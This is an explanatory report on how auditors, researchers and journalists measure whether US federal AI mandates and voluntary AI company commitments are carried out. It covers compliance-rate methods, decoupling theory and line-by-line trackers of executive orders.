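# Measuring whether AI governance commitments are actually implemented

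## Who makes AI governance commitments and who checks them

AI governance commitments are requirements or promises about how an organisation will build, buy, test or use artificial intelligence. Many are mandates, in which Congress or the president orders federal agencies to do something, such as publish a list of the AI systems they use. Others are voluntary, as when a company promises the public that outside experts will test its models before release. Measuring implementation means finding out whether the agency or company (the "covered body") did what it was ordered to do or promised to do. Budget officials, government auditors, academics and reporters all try to do this, but their access to the evidence varies widely.

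In January 2024, three months after President Joe Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), who had already divided the order into requirements, or single actions that can be checked separately, tested that claim. They counted 21 requirements that were due and that the White House listed as complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 of these as fully done and found that most of the others were under way. For a new working group on AI at the Department of Transportation, the researchers found nothing specific beyond the White House's own announcement. The group may well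 have existed, but outsiders could not confirm it from the public record.

### Federal orders, laws and memos

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Orders on AI tend to be general, so the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) follows them with detailed memos telling agencies how to carry them out. Congress has also passed laws on AI.

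In February 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019), which made AI research a budget priority and directed OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI in the private sector. In December 2020, he signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), which covers the government's own use of AI. It requires agencies to follow nine principles (for example, AI should be accurate, secure and regularly monitored), to list their AI uses every year, and to fix or retire any that conflict with the order. This yearly list, called the AI use case inventory, is a main source of evidence on what agencies do with AI.

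The AI in Government Act became law later that month. It requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and each agency to publish a plan for following that guidance. In the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, Congress made the inventory a legal requirement for five years. Both acts appear as notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director*.

In October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in it, ranging from visa appointments for AI experts to safety reports from the developers of the most powerful models. OMB followed in March 2024 with memo M-24-10, on governing AI inside agencies and managing its risks. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and that April OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21,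 *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). M-25-21 requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, a public compliance plan and safeguards for "high-impact AI", which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 AI requirements in force in July 2025 that apply across the government or affect all of it. Its report, *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), draws them from five laws, six orders and three guidance documents. In June 2026 Trump signed a further order, which gives agencies new duties to defend government computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes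 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### Company promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to test models internally and with outsiders before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), encourage outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with large social problems. By the end of the year 15 companies had signed. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

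The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul. The first sixteen companies to join, some of them outside the United States, promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how a company tests its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. A few firms already had one, including Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, so an outside checker must first establish which version applied on a given date.

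### Legal force, penalties and named checkers

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* states that the 2019 and 2020 orders and the AI in Government Act "carry the force of law". Agencies have to obey them, but that legal force is of little use to anyone else. Both orders end with a clause saying that they create no right a person could enforce in court against the government, and the White House (2025) repeated the clause in Executive Order 14179, which led to M-25-21. Neither statute contains a penalty for a missed deadline or an empty inventory.

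Congress did not appoint an auditor either. The Advancing American AI Act requires OMB to brief congressional committees on AI contracts and some pilot projects, but not on the inventories.

| Text | Legal force | Penalty | Checker under the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | Binds agencies | None | OMB receives agency plans |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Binds agencies, except Defense and intelligence | None | Each agency audits itself |
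| AI in Government Act (2020) | Statute; binds OMB and agencies | None | OMB receives agency plans, which are also public |
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Statute; inventory duty excludes Defense and intelligence | None | No auditor; OMB briefs Congress on some parts |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Bound agencies | None for agencies | A White House council coordinated the work |
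| OMB memo M-24-10 (2024, replaced 2025) | Bound agencies | No fine; duty to stop non-compliant uses | OMB and the agency's chief AI officer |
| OMB memo M-25-21 (2025) | Binds agencies | No fine; duty to stop non-compliant high-impact uses | OMB and the agency's chief AI officer |
| White House voluntary commitments (2023) | None | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None | None | Nobody; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any |
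| Company safety frameworks | None of their own | None of their own | Whomever the company chooses |

Federal agencies must safely discontinue a high-impact AI use that does not meet the minimum practices in M-25-21, which include testing before deployment and a written impact assessment. This requirement is the closest thing to a sanction on the federal side, but each agency judges its own compliance. The agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance but also promotes AI across the agency, and can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment is also an agency employee, though one who took no part in developing the system.

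One company commitment is now law in California. An act the governor signed in September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties if they do not.

### From an order to an agency's practice

A presidential order usually reaches an agency in stages. The president directs OMB to write a memo, OMB tells agencies to write plans, and the agencies then have to change what their staff do. Work can stall at any stage, and a checker who looks only at the last one may blame the wrong office.

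OMB has missed more than one deadline for AI guidance. Executive Order 13859 gave it 180 days, until August 2019, to issue a memo on regulating AI, but OMB issued it in November 2020. The AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI. OMB issued that guidance, M-24-10, in March 2024, about thirty months late. GAO found in December 2023 that agencies had been unable to write the plans the law required because the OMB guidance they had to follow did not exist. A count of missing plans in that period would have measured OMB's delay more than the agencies' reluctance.

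Memo M-25-21 gave agencies 180 days to publish compliance plans and 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that the safeguards for high-impact AI were in place. A plan published on time shows that an agency wrote one, but not whether, for example, a benefits office tested its fraud-detection software.

Agencies also decide which of their systems a rule covers, and they can exclude many of them at this step. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for federal hiring decisions, including pre-employment screening. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM considers that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer scrutiny.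 The two positions can be reconciled if a human makes the decision and the software only assists. But under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so much depends on how an office interprets "principal basis". An agency that reads the term narrowly could run a screening tool without the safeguards for high-impact AI and still consider itself fully compliant.

A voluntary commitment takes a shorter path from promise to practice, but one that is harder for outsiders to see. The same company makes the promise, turns it into internal rules and carries them out. The White House commitments did not require companies to publish a plan for doing this.

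### What each checker can see

OMB regularly receives the most complete information about federal agencies' AI use. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies sent it their inventories of AI uses by December 22, 2025, and had until January 28, 2026 to post public versions. The public versions can be less complete because agencies may remove uses, or details of uses, that the law exempts from disclosure, though OMB forbids withholding information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. Agencies must also tell OMB within 30 days when they grant or revoke a waiver.

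Most of what OMB receives is self-reported by agencies. For a deployed high-impact system, the form has a multiple-choice question on whether pre-deployment testing took place but no field for the results. OMB can ask for more under M-25-21. It is also an interested party, because it wrote the memo, answers to the president whose policy the memo carries out, and by GAO's count had 15 AI requirements of its own to meet in July 2025.

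GAO is outside the executive branch, and its auditors can interview officials and compare an agency's records with its claims. In 2023 GAO examined the inventories and found incomplete and inaccurate entries. But officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet the auditors for the 2025 review. The science office sent written comments, while OMB did not respond to a request for comments. GAO also cannot compel an agency to act on its findings. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025.

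Inspectors general are auditors who work inside a single department but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They have a legal right to the department's records, which can include test reports and internal emails that an inventory leaves out. The Advancing American AI Act gave the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to identify what training the office's staff needed to understand AI systems and how to audit them, but it does not require an audit.

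University researchers mostly work from public documents. The Stanford group searched for evidence across more than 200 federal agencies for a 2022 study, and its follow-up, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), examined compliance plans and the appointment of chief AI officers. Anyone can repeat such a check, but outsiders can't always tell secrecy from inaction. For example, the Department of Homeland Security did not release detailed information about the assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure that agencies made under Biden's order, and the researchers accepted that there were security reasons for this.

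Journalists can obtain material that agencies haven't put on their websites, through sources or leaks, and they are often the first to notice a change in policy. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, hosts a copy of OMB's inventory instructions. But reporters choose stories that are interesting, so a lack of coverage isn't a sign of compliance.

Advocacy groups use the same public material, and they can also file requests under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. OMB cites the act's exemptions as grounds for leaving a use out of a public inventory, so an agency may refuse a request on the same grounds, but a lawsuit can at least make it justify the exemption to a judge. The act does not apply to private companies, so for those the groups rely on what a firm publishes, what its employees disclose and what it chooses to answer in a questionnaire.

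Companies may give paid auditors much more access, including to unreleased models and internal test records. The contract determines what the auditors can examine and whether anyone else can read their findings. Auditors who want to be hired again also have a reason to be lenient, and an outsider who sees only a summary can't easily tell whether they were.

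## What it means for a commitment to be implemented

Before these checkers can report whether an agency or company kept a commitment, they have to decide what counts as keeping it. "Implementation", "compliance" and "effectiveness" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An organisation can achieve one without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

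Implementation means carrying out the actions a commitment calls for. Compliance means that conduct matches the text of the commitment, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the degree to which the commitment produces its intended result. Scholars of international treaties use similar terms, and Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, treats compliance and effectiveness as separate subjects.

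Implementation takes time, so a checker looks for a record of who did what and when. The checker judges compliance by comparing conduct on a given date with the text of the commitment. Effectiveness is the hardest to establish because showing that a commitment caused a result requires estimating what would have happened without it.

OMB issued its guidance on agencies' use of AI after the statutory deadline, so it implemented the requirement but did not fully comply with it. A tracker that allows only "done" and "not done" cannot record both facts.

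A company can also comply with a commitment without changing its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, already had safety frameworks when they promised in Seoul to publish them, so both met the promise simply to publish on the day they made it. A checker should mark that promise as kept without crediting the summit for the two documents. The promise could still matter later, for instance if it stops a company from quietly withdrawing its framework when competition gets tougher.

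The text of a published plan does not always show whether anything useful happened. An agency that has to publish a plan complies with that duty even if the entries read "None", as the Department of Energy's did. If the agency searched its programmes and had nothing to report, "None" is also a complete and accurate answer. But the plan would look identical if nobody had searched and the agency had done little beyond producing the document.

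A safeguard can also be fully in place and prevent no harm. A benefits office might test its fraud-detection software before using it, as the rules require, and keep good records. But if the test uses old claims, the software could pass and then wrongly flag honest claimants whose circumstances did not appear in those claims. The office would have implemented the safeguard and complied with the rules without preventing the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. In another office, the same test might prevent nothing because the software was already sound, which would not be a flaw in the test. To tell these situations apart, a checker needs to know how often claimants were wrongly flagged and what happened in comparable offices that did no testing.

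Harm can also fall without compliance. If the office stops using the software to save money, the wrongful flags stop, even though nobody has followed the rule.

### Nominal compliance and decoupling

Nominal compliance means meeting the formal terms of a requirement without adopting the practice it is meant to bring about. For example, a written impact assessment is supposed to inform the decision about whether to use a system. An agency that made the decision first and then copied its answers from an older assessment would satisfy the rule, even though the new assessment played no part in the decision.

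Organisation theorists have studied such gaps since the 1970s under the name "decoupling". *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt departments, job titles and written procedures not only to coordinate work, as the standard theory of the time held, but also to look proper to the outside world. This explained why researchers kept finding rules that staff often broke and decisions that nobody carried out. Laws, professions and public opinion create shared beliefs, which the paper calls "myths", about what a well-run organisation should have. An organisation that conforms to these myths gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not its work improves.

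The rules are general, however, and many particular cases do not fit them. An organisation that closely inspected its own work would mostly create a public record of inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore keep their formal structure separate from their daily activity. An organisation leaves its goals vague, delegates work to professionals and counts what it does rather than what it achieves. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote. The organisation also keeps inspection to a minimum or turns it into a ceremony. Outsiders often go along with this, as when accrediting agencies accept an institution's credentials at face value.

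If Meyer and Rowan are right, there will be least evidence about results where compliance is most ceremonial. Because OMB's inventory form has no field for test results, an agency with a ceremonial testing programme could complete it as easily as one with a serious programme. But a gap between official structure and actual work does not prove bad faith or even bad work. Meyer and Rowan argue that committed staff often sort out problems informally behind the official structure, and call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

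Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, applied similar ideas to legal compliance. Her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* examined how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work, she argued that employers must work out for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and has weak enforcement. They respond by creating offices and positions, and other employers copy the responses that survive legal challenge.

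The same episode covers a 1999 article by Edelman and two co-authors on the grievance procedures employers set up to handle discrimination complaints internally. Courts sometimes came to treat having a procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply, whether or not it reduced discrimination, so the organisations subject to a law helped define what obeying it meant. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) identified the lack of clear outcome measures as another contributor to symbolic compliance.

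US federal AI policy has all three features in Edelman's 1992 argument. The term "principal basis" leaves room for interpretation, many duties concern plans, officials and assessments, and the texts contain no fines for agencies. A checker who asks only whether an agency has a chief AI officer could repeat the courts' mistake. Asking what the officer has delayed, changed or stopped would be more informative.

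Decoupling theory long focused on policies that organisations did not put into practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that another gap, which they called "means–ends" decoupling, had become more common and more consequential. In this kind of decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy, but the practice has no clear connection to the goal. They expected such organisations to grow more complex, to keep reforming themselves and often to divert resources from their core goals. The benefits office with the conscientiously run but useless test is an example of means–ends decoupling rather than nominal compliance, because the testing does take place.

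Site visits and internal records can reveal a policy that staff ignore, but they will not show that a well-run procedure achieves nothing. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found little evidence that firms' internal compliance structures reduce prohibited conduct, even though several areas of US law reduce the liability of firms that have "effective" ones. More demanding rules may not help either. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* describes a trade-off between compliance and achievement in sustainability standards, where practices are hard to observe or their effects are hard to determine. Strictly enforcing a detailed rule can keep people doing what it lists when something else would work better.

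A survey can also hide the difference. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 non-profit organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked whether they produced a strategy or planning document. Ninety-three said they had a plan or were creating their first one. But the documents they called strategic plans varied enormously, and so did their use. Some leaders believed fervently in planning, while others struggled to put their plans into practice. A yes-or-no question about AI compliance plans would hide the same differences between agencies.

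*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, by Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. If so, an agency that complies nominally may be doing what its superiors intended. But outsiders can rarely prove what officials privately expected, so the purpose stated in the rule's text is the more workable standard.

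### Shallow promises and high compliance rates

Even genuine compliance may mean little if the promise was easy to keep. In the early 1990s a group of scholars reported that governments mostly complied with international agreements and that punishment had little to do with it. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but disputed the earlier scholars' interpretation of it.

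Downs and colleagues compared the reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues called the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty "depth", meaning how far an agreement requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.

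They argue that governments choose which treaties to make and avoid those they expect to break, so most treaties are shallow. Deeper treaties create a greater temptation to cheat and therefore need stronger enforcement. On this argument, a high compliance rate under weak enforcement does not show that governments would keep a more demanding promise.

The premise about choice is plausible, since negotiators have little reason to spend years on an agreement that everyone will ignore. But governments sometimes break treaties they have signed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. Downs and colleagues discuss these breaches but consider violations of such treaties infrequent.

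Applying the premise to mandates raises a bigger problem, because a federal agency cannot decline an executive order the way a company can decline to sign a voluntary commitment. Selection can still occur earlier, if the officials who draft an order fill it with tasks that agencies have already started. A high completion rate would then partly reflect which tasks the officials chose.

Downs and colleagues support the claim that most treaties are shallow by pointing to the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend before signing. They admit that both estimates are crude. Industry may also cut emissions early because it expects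 a treaty, which makes the treaty look shallower than it was.

Some agreements without enforcement provisions do look deep. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), for example, cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist but question whether START was as deep as it seems, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but if a change of circumstances can explain away any deep treaty that succeeds, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their view.

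They model the link between depth and enforcement with two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff. Each country gains if it raises its tariff while the other keeps its tariff low, so an agreement lasts only if each would lose more from the other's retaliation than it would gain by cheating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs the threat of two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

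The model applies only where each party would gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues accept that if such situations are uncommon, "the argument fizzles". The scholars they criticised, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, thought most breaches had other causes, such as ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or economic change. If so, the remedies are clearer rules, practical help and more transparency. Downs and colleagues also acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

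The two sides interpret the history of oil pollution at sea differently. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited oil discharges from tankers, but actual discharges were several times the legal limit. Governments then began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The requirement made violations easier to see, which supports the argument for transparency. But it also let ports detain any ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because violations became easier to see and to punish at the same time, the example cannot show how much either change would have achieved alone.

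The selection argument is most useful as a warning about voluntary AI commitments, which companies can decline and which carry no penalty. Perfect compliance could mean that companies changed their behaviour or that they promised what they were already doing. Checkers can help distinguish these cases by recording, for each promise, what the company did in the year before it signed.

### Five choices behind a compliance rate

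To turn a text into a compliance rate, a checker has to choose what to count, whose conduct to count, what evidence to accept, what to do when evidence is missing, and how much weight to give each item. Two careful checkers can make different choices and get different rates from the same facts.

Checkers usually count either requirements or indicators. An indicator is a question with a fixed scoring rule that stands for part of a commitment, such as "Has the company published the results of outside testing?" Requirements stay closer to the commitment's wording, while indicators make it easier to compare companies that carry out the same promise in different ways. With either one, the checker has to decide how to divide a commitment into units, and this can change the score. Under the White House promise of internal and outside testing, a company that did only the internal testing scores 0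 percent if the promise is a single all-or-nothing unit and 50 percent if it is two units.

The number of covered bodies is the denominator of the implementation rate. If 20 agencies publish a plan, the rate is 83 percent when the commitment covers 24 large agencies, but 25 percent when it covers 80 agencies of all sizes. The same problem arises inside an agency when a rule applies only to certain systems. Suppose an agency has safeguards in place for six of its ten high-impact systems, a rate of 60 percent. If it then decides that three of the other four are not high-impact, its rate rises to 86 percent (six of seven), although it has not protected anyone else. A checker can guard against this by publishing the list of systems and recording every reclassification.

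Rules about evidence can matter just as much. For the 90-day actions in Biden's order, someone who accepted the White House's word would report 100 percent implementation, while someone who required public confirmation, as Stanford HAI did, would report 52 percent. A checker needs to decide whether an official's statement, a published document or a record of the work is enough, and apply that standard to every covered body. Detecting compliance in name only may require a different kind of evidence for the same requirement.

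#### When evidence is missing

Suppose an order contains ten requirements for an agency. A checker finds that the agency has carried out four and has not carried out two. The checker marks the other four "unverified" because the evidence is inconclusive. The agency's compliance rate then depends on how the checker counts those four.

| Treatment of the four unverified requirements | Calculation | Compliance rate |
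|---|---|---|
| Count them as not done | 4 ÷ 10 | 40 percent |
| Leave them out | 4 ÷ 6 | 67 percent |
| Count them as done | 8 ÷ 10 | 80 percent |

Counting missing evidence as failure gives agencies a reason to publish, but it penalises those that did the work and had good reason to keep it secret. Leaving out the unverified requirements assumes that the agency implemented them at the same rate as the ones the checker could verify. This overstates implementation if agencies tend to publicise their successes but not their failures, and understates it if most of the missing evidence concerns completed but confidential work.

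A checker can avoid guessing by reporting the lowest and highest rates that the evidence allows. If D is the number of requirements done, U the number unverified and N the total, the lower bound is D/N and the upper bound is (D + U)/N. In the example, the true rate lies between 40 and 80 percent, and the gap of 40 percentage points is the share of requirements left unverified, U/N. The bounds hold only if the checker classified the other six requirements correctly, and they are not a statistical margin of error.

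More evidence narrows the range. If the checker learns that the agency carried out one of the unverified requirements but not another, the bounds become 50 and 70 percent.

Bounds also prevent unjustified rankings. A second agency might have carried out five of the same ten requirements and failed to carry out four, with one unverified. It would score higher than the original agency, 50 percent to 40, if the checker counted unverified requirements as failures, but lower, 56 percent to 67, if the checker left them out. Its bounds are 50 and 60 percent, which fall inside the original agency's range of 40 to 80 percent, so the evidence does not show which agency complied more fully.

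#### How much each item counts

The percentage of requirements met gives every requirement the same weight, so naming an official counts as much as testing a system that decides who receives benefits. It also gives more weight to whichever part of a text the checker split into the most requirements.

Suppose the four completed requirements in the original example were administrative, such as appointing an official or publishing a plan, and the other six concerned testing and monitoring AI systems. If each of those six counts double, the total weight is 16. The agency has earned 4 of the 16 for certain and could have earned up to 12, so its bounds fall from 40 and 80 percent to 25 and 75 percent.

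How much weight each item should get depends on what a reader cares about, so no single set of weights is correct. A checker can fix the weights before collecting evidence, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular agency or company. The checker can also publish the status of every item so that readers can apply their own weights.

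## Tracking executive orders line by line

In line-level tracking, a checker lists every requirement in a text and gives each one its own status. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) used this method to measure how much US agencies had done to carry out the government's early AI policy, set out in Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act. Their paper grew out of the 2022 Stanford study that searched more than 200 agencies. Stanford researchers later tracked Biden's AI order in a similar way, and GAO reviewed part of the same order with access to officials and internal documents. The three groups rated 27, 71 and 100 percent of the requirements they examined as fully implemented, respectively. These figures differ partly because the groups counted different things and accepted different evidence.

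### How the method works

Lawrence and colleagues read the three texts and extracted every instruction to act, usually marked by a phrase such as "shall publish" or "shall review". For each one, they recorded the wording, the office responsible, the expected result, any deadline, the type of requirement and its status.

They sorted the requirements into three types. A time-boxed requirement has a deadline, such as a report due within 90 days. An open-ended requirement calls for a specific result but sets no date. An ongoing requirement is a continuing duty, such as to "pursue" an objective or "consider" an action, and often has no specific deliverable. Some types are easier to check than others. With a dated report, a checker knows what to look for and when it should exist, but an official can fully comply with a duty to consider something during a meeting without leaving any evidence.

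The researchers relied on material that was public by November 23, 2022. Two of the requirements, publishing a plan on AI regulation and publishing an inventory of AI uses, applied to many agencies. For these, the researchers ran the same four searches for every agency. They tried the web address where the agency was supposed to post the document, a general web search with fixed terms, the agency's own search page and the government's central AI website. They kept the searches simple because the public should be able to find such documents easily. A fixed procedure also stops a checker from searching harder for some agencies' documents than for others', though it can miss a document that an agency posted under an unexpected name.

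Each requirement then received one of three statuses: implemented, not implemented or not known. Late work counted as implemented, including a report on cloud computing for AI research that a White House committee finished about 16 months after its deadline. An ongoing duty counted if public information strongly suggested that agencies were carrying it out. Lawrence and colleagues resolved ambiguous evidence in the agencies' favour, assuming that officials had at least made a good-faith effort. This mostly meant marking an item "not known" instead of "not implemented", so it did little to raise the number of requirements marked implemented.

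The written rules for two of the labels overlap. A dated requirement was "not implemented" if no public information confirmed that the agency had met it, and "not known" if there was no public reporting, so a requirement with no public reporting fits both. The results suggest that the researchers chose between the labels by asking whether the text required publication. That is a sensible test, because an agency that had to post a plan on its website and hasn't done so has probably failed, whereas an internal report to the president could exist without anyone outside knowing. But someone else applying the same written rules might have divided the cases differently.

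### What Lawrence and colleagues found

The paper's appendices give the status of 45 requirements, leaving out one whose deadline had not yet passed. The last column below shows the lower bound, which counts every unverified requirement as not done, and the upper bound, which counts them all as done.

| Text | Implemented | Unverified | Not implemented | Total | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
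| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 | 39 to 96 percent |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 13 to 88 percent |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 17 to 33 percent |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 | 27 to 84 percent |

The paper's main text contains errors, so its figures differ from those given here. Lawrence and colleagues write that agencies had implemented 11 of the 45 requirements, "or roughly 27 percent", but 11 of 45 is 24 percent, while 12 of 45 is 27 percent. The text also gives 26 requirements as unconfirmed and seven as not implemented, which brings the total to only 44. The appendix tables list the requirements by section number and show 12 as implemented.

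The outer column headings in the paper's summary table also appear to be swapped. As printed, the table shows agencies implementing 67 percent of the AI in Government Act and failing to implement 17 percent. According to the appendix, they had implemented one of the Act's six requirements and failed to implement four. The abstract's statement that fewer than 40 percent of requirements could be verified is true under either count, but a loose description of 27 percent.

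In a smaller inconsistency, the methods appendix cites a presidential memorandum on national security as an example of an item marked "not implemented", but in the results, the only requirement of the 2019 order with that status is the one for agency plans. If the memorandum is among the 26 unverified items and should be counted as not implemented, the upper bound falls from 84 to 82 percent.

Because 58 percent of the requirements are unverified, the overall result could mean anything from widespread neglect to fairly good implementation. The figures for individual texts are more informative. Even if agencies had met the Act's one unverified requirement, they would have implemented only a third of it, which is less than the confirmed minimum for the 2019 order. Agencies therefore implemented a larger share of that order than of the Act, provided the researchers classified the other items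 correctly. The ranges for the two executive orders overlap between 39 and 88 percent, so this evidence doesn't show which order agencies implemented more fully.

A simple count can also hide details of the Act's results. Two of its four failures, the missing OMB guidance and the missing agency plans, came from OMB's delay. The Office of Personnel Management was responsible for the other two. It had to plan and then create a formal job category for AI specialists, and to estimate how many the government needed. The one success was an AI centre at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying. As evidence, Lawrence and colleagues cite a magazine article from August 2020, four months before the Act became law, so the centre already existed when Congress required it.

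The tracker is also limited in how it scores requirements that apply to many agencies. It gives the whole duty to publish AI plans a single "not implemented", although five of the 41 agencies examined had published one, and counts this the same as one official's missed report. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that not all provisions matter equally, and they published the full list so that readers could judge individual items.

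#### Whether deadlines help

According to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), the earlier research found that agencies had verifiably met executive order requirements with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than those without. The appendix figures show a smaller difference. Across the two orders, agencies had verifiably met 32 percent of requirements with deadlines (7 of 22) and 24 percent of those without (4 of 17). When the Act is included, the rates are almost the same, at 27 percent (7 of 26) and 26 percent (5 of 19).

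The researchers could more often determine whether agencies had met a requirement when it had a deadline. They could not verify 12 of the 26 requirements with deadlines, compared with 14 of the 19 without. All seven confirmed failures involved requirements with deadlines. An order made up mostly of undated requirements would therefore produce few confirmed failures, however badly agencies carried it out.

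### The tracker for Biden's order

Stanford researchers published a tracker for Executive Order 14110 in November 2023, less than three weeks after Biden signed it. They traced the order's 150 requirements to more than 50 federal bodies. They found that 72 percent of the requirements had deadlines, almost all within a year, and the other 42 had none. The share with deadlines ranged from 90 percent in the section on safety to 50 percent in the sections on workers and privacy, so outsiders could expect to learn more about the safety section than about the other two.

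The White House began publishing lists of completed actions, which gave the researchers specific claims to test. For each requirement, Stanford HAI recorded separate statuses according to the White House, the responsible agency and outside evidence. The accounts differ in these four examples from the tracker.

| Requirement | White House | Responsible agency | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
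| Treasury: publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented; the report is public |
| Commerce: make developers of the most powerful models report on safety testing | Implemented | Implemented or in progress | In progress; no public list of the companies covered |
| State and Homeland Security: speed up visas for AI experts and keep enough appointments available | Implemented | Implemented | In progress; no evidence on appointments |
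| State: consider updating the list of skills for exchange visitors | Implemented | No statement found | Not verifiably implemented |

#### How the researchers assigned a status

A requirement counted as "implemented" only if there was enough public evidence, apart from the White House's own list, that it had been fully implemented. The National Science Foundation's pilot of a shared computing resource for AI researchers met this test easily because it had a website, and the foundation, other agencies and outside partners had announced it.

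The "in progress" status covered partial completion, unclear progress and duties that require continuing action. In its 90-day assessment of the visa requirement, for example, Stanford HAI accepted a pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States as meeting the part about faster processing. But the order also called for enough appointments to remain available, which the pilot alone did not establish. In the later version of the tracker, Stanford HAI cites wider use of interview waivers for the faster processing and counts the renewal pilot towards a separate requirement. The status stayed the same, but the change shows that matching actions to lines takes judgement.

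"Not verifiably implemented" meant the researchers had found no conclusive evidence beyond the White House's claim. They applied it to the order's provisions on AI in transportation, including the working group they could not trace. By using this label, they avoided accusing an agency of failure when it may have done the work in private. Unlike the earlier tracker, this one has no separate status for confirmed failure.

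Duties to "consider" something were especially hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell an agency that carefully considered a proposal and rejected it from one that never discussed it. The State Department had to consider a programme for renewing visas inside the country, and Stanford HAI marked this as implemented because the department launched one. The department also had to consider new criteria for the exchange visitor list. The White House said the department had evaluated the options, but the researchers found no separate evidence.

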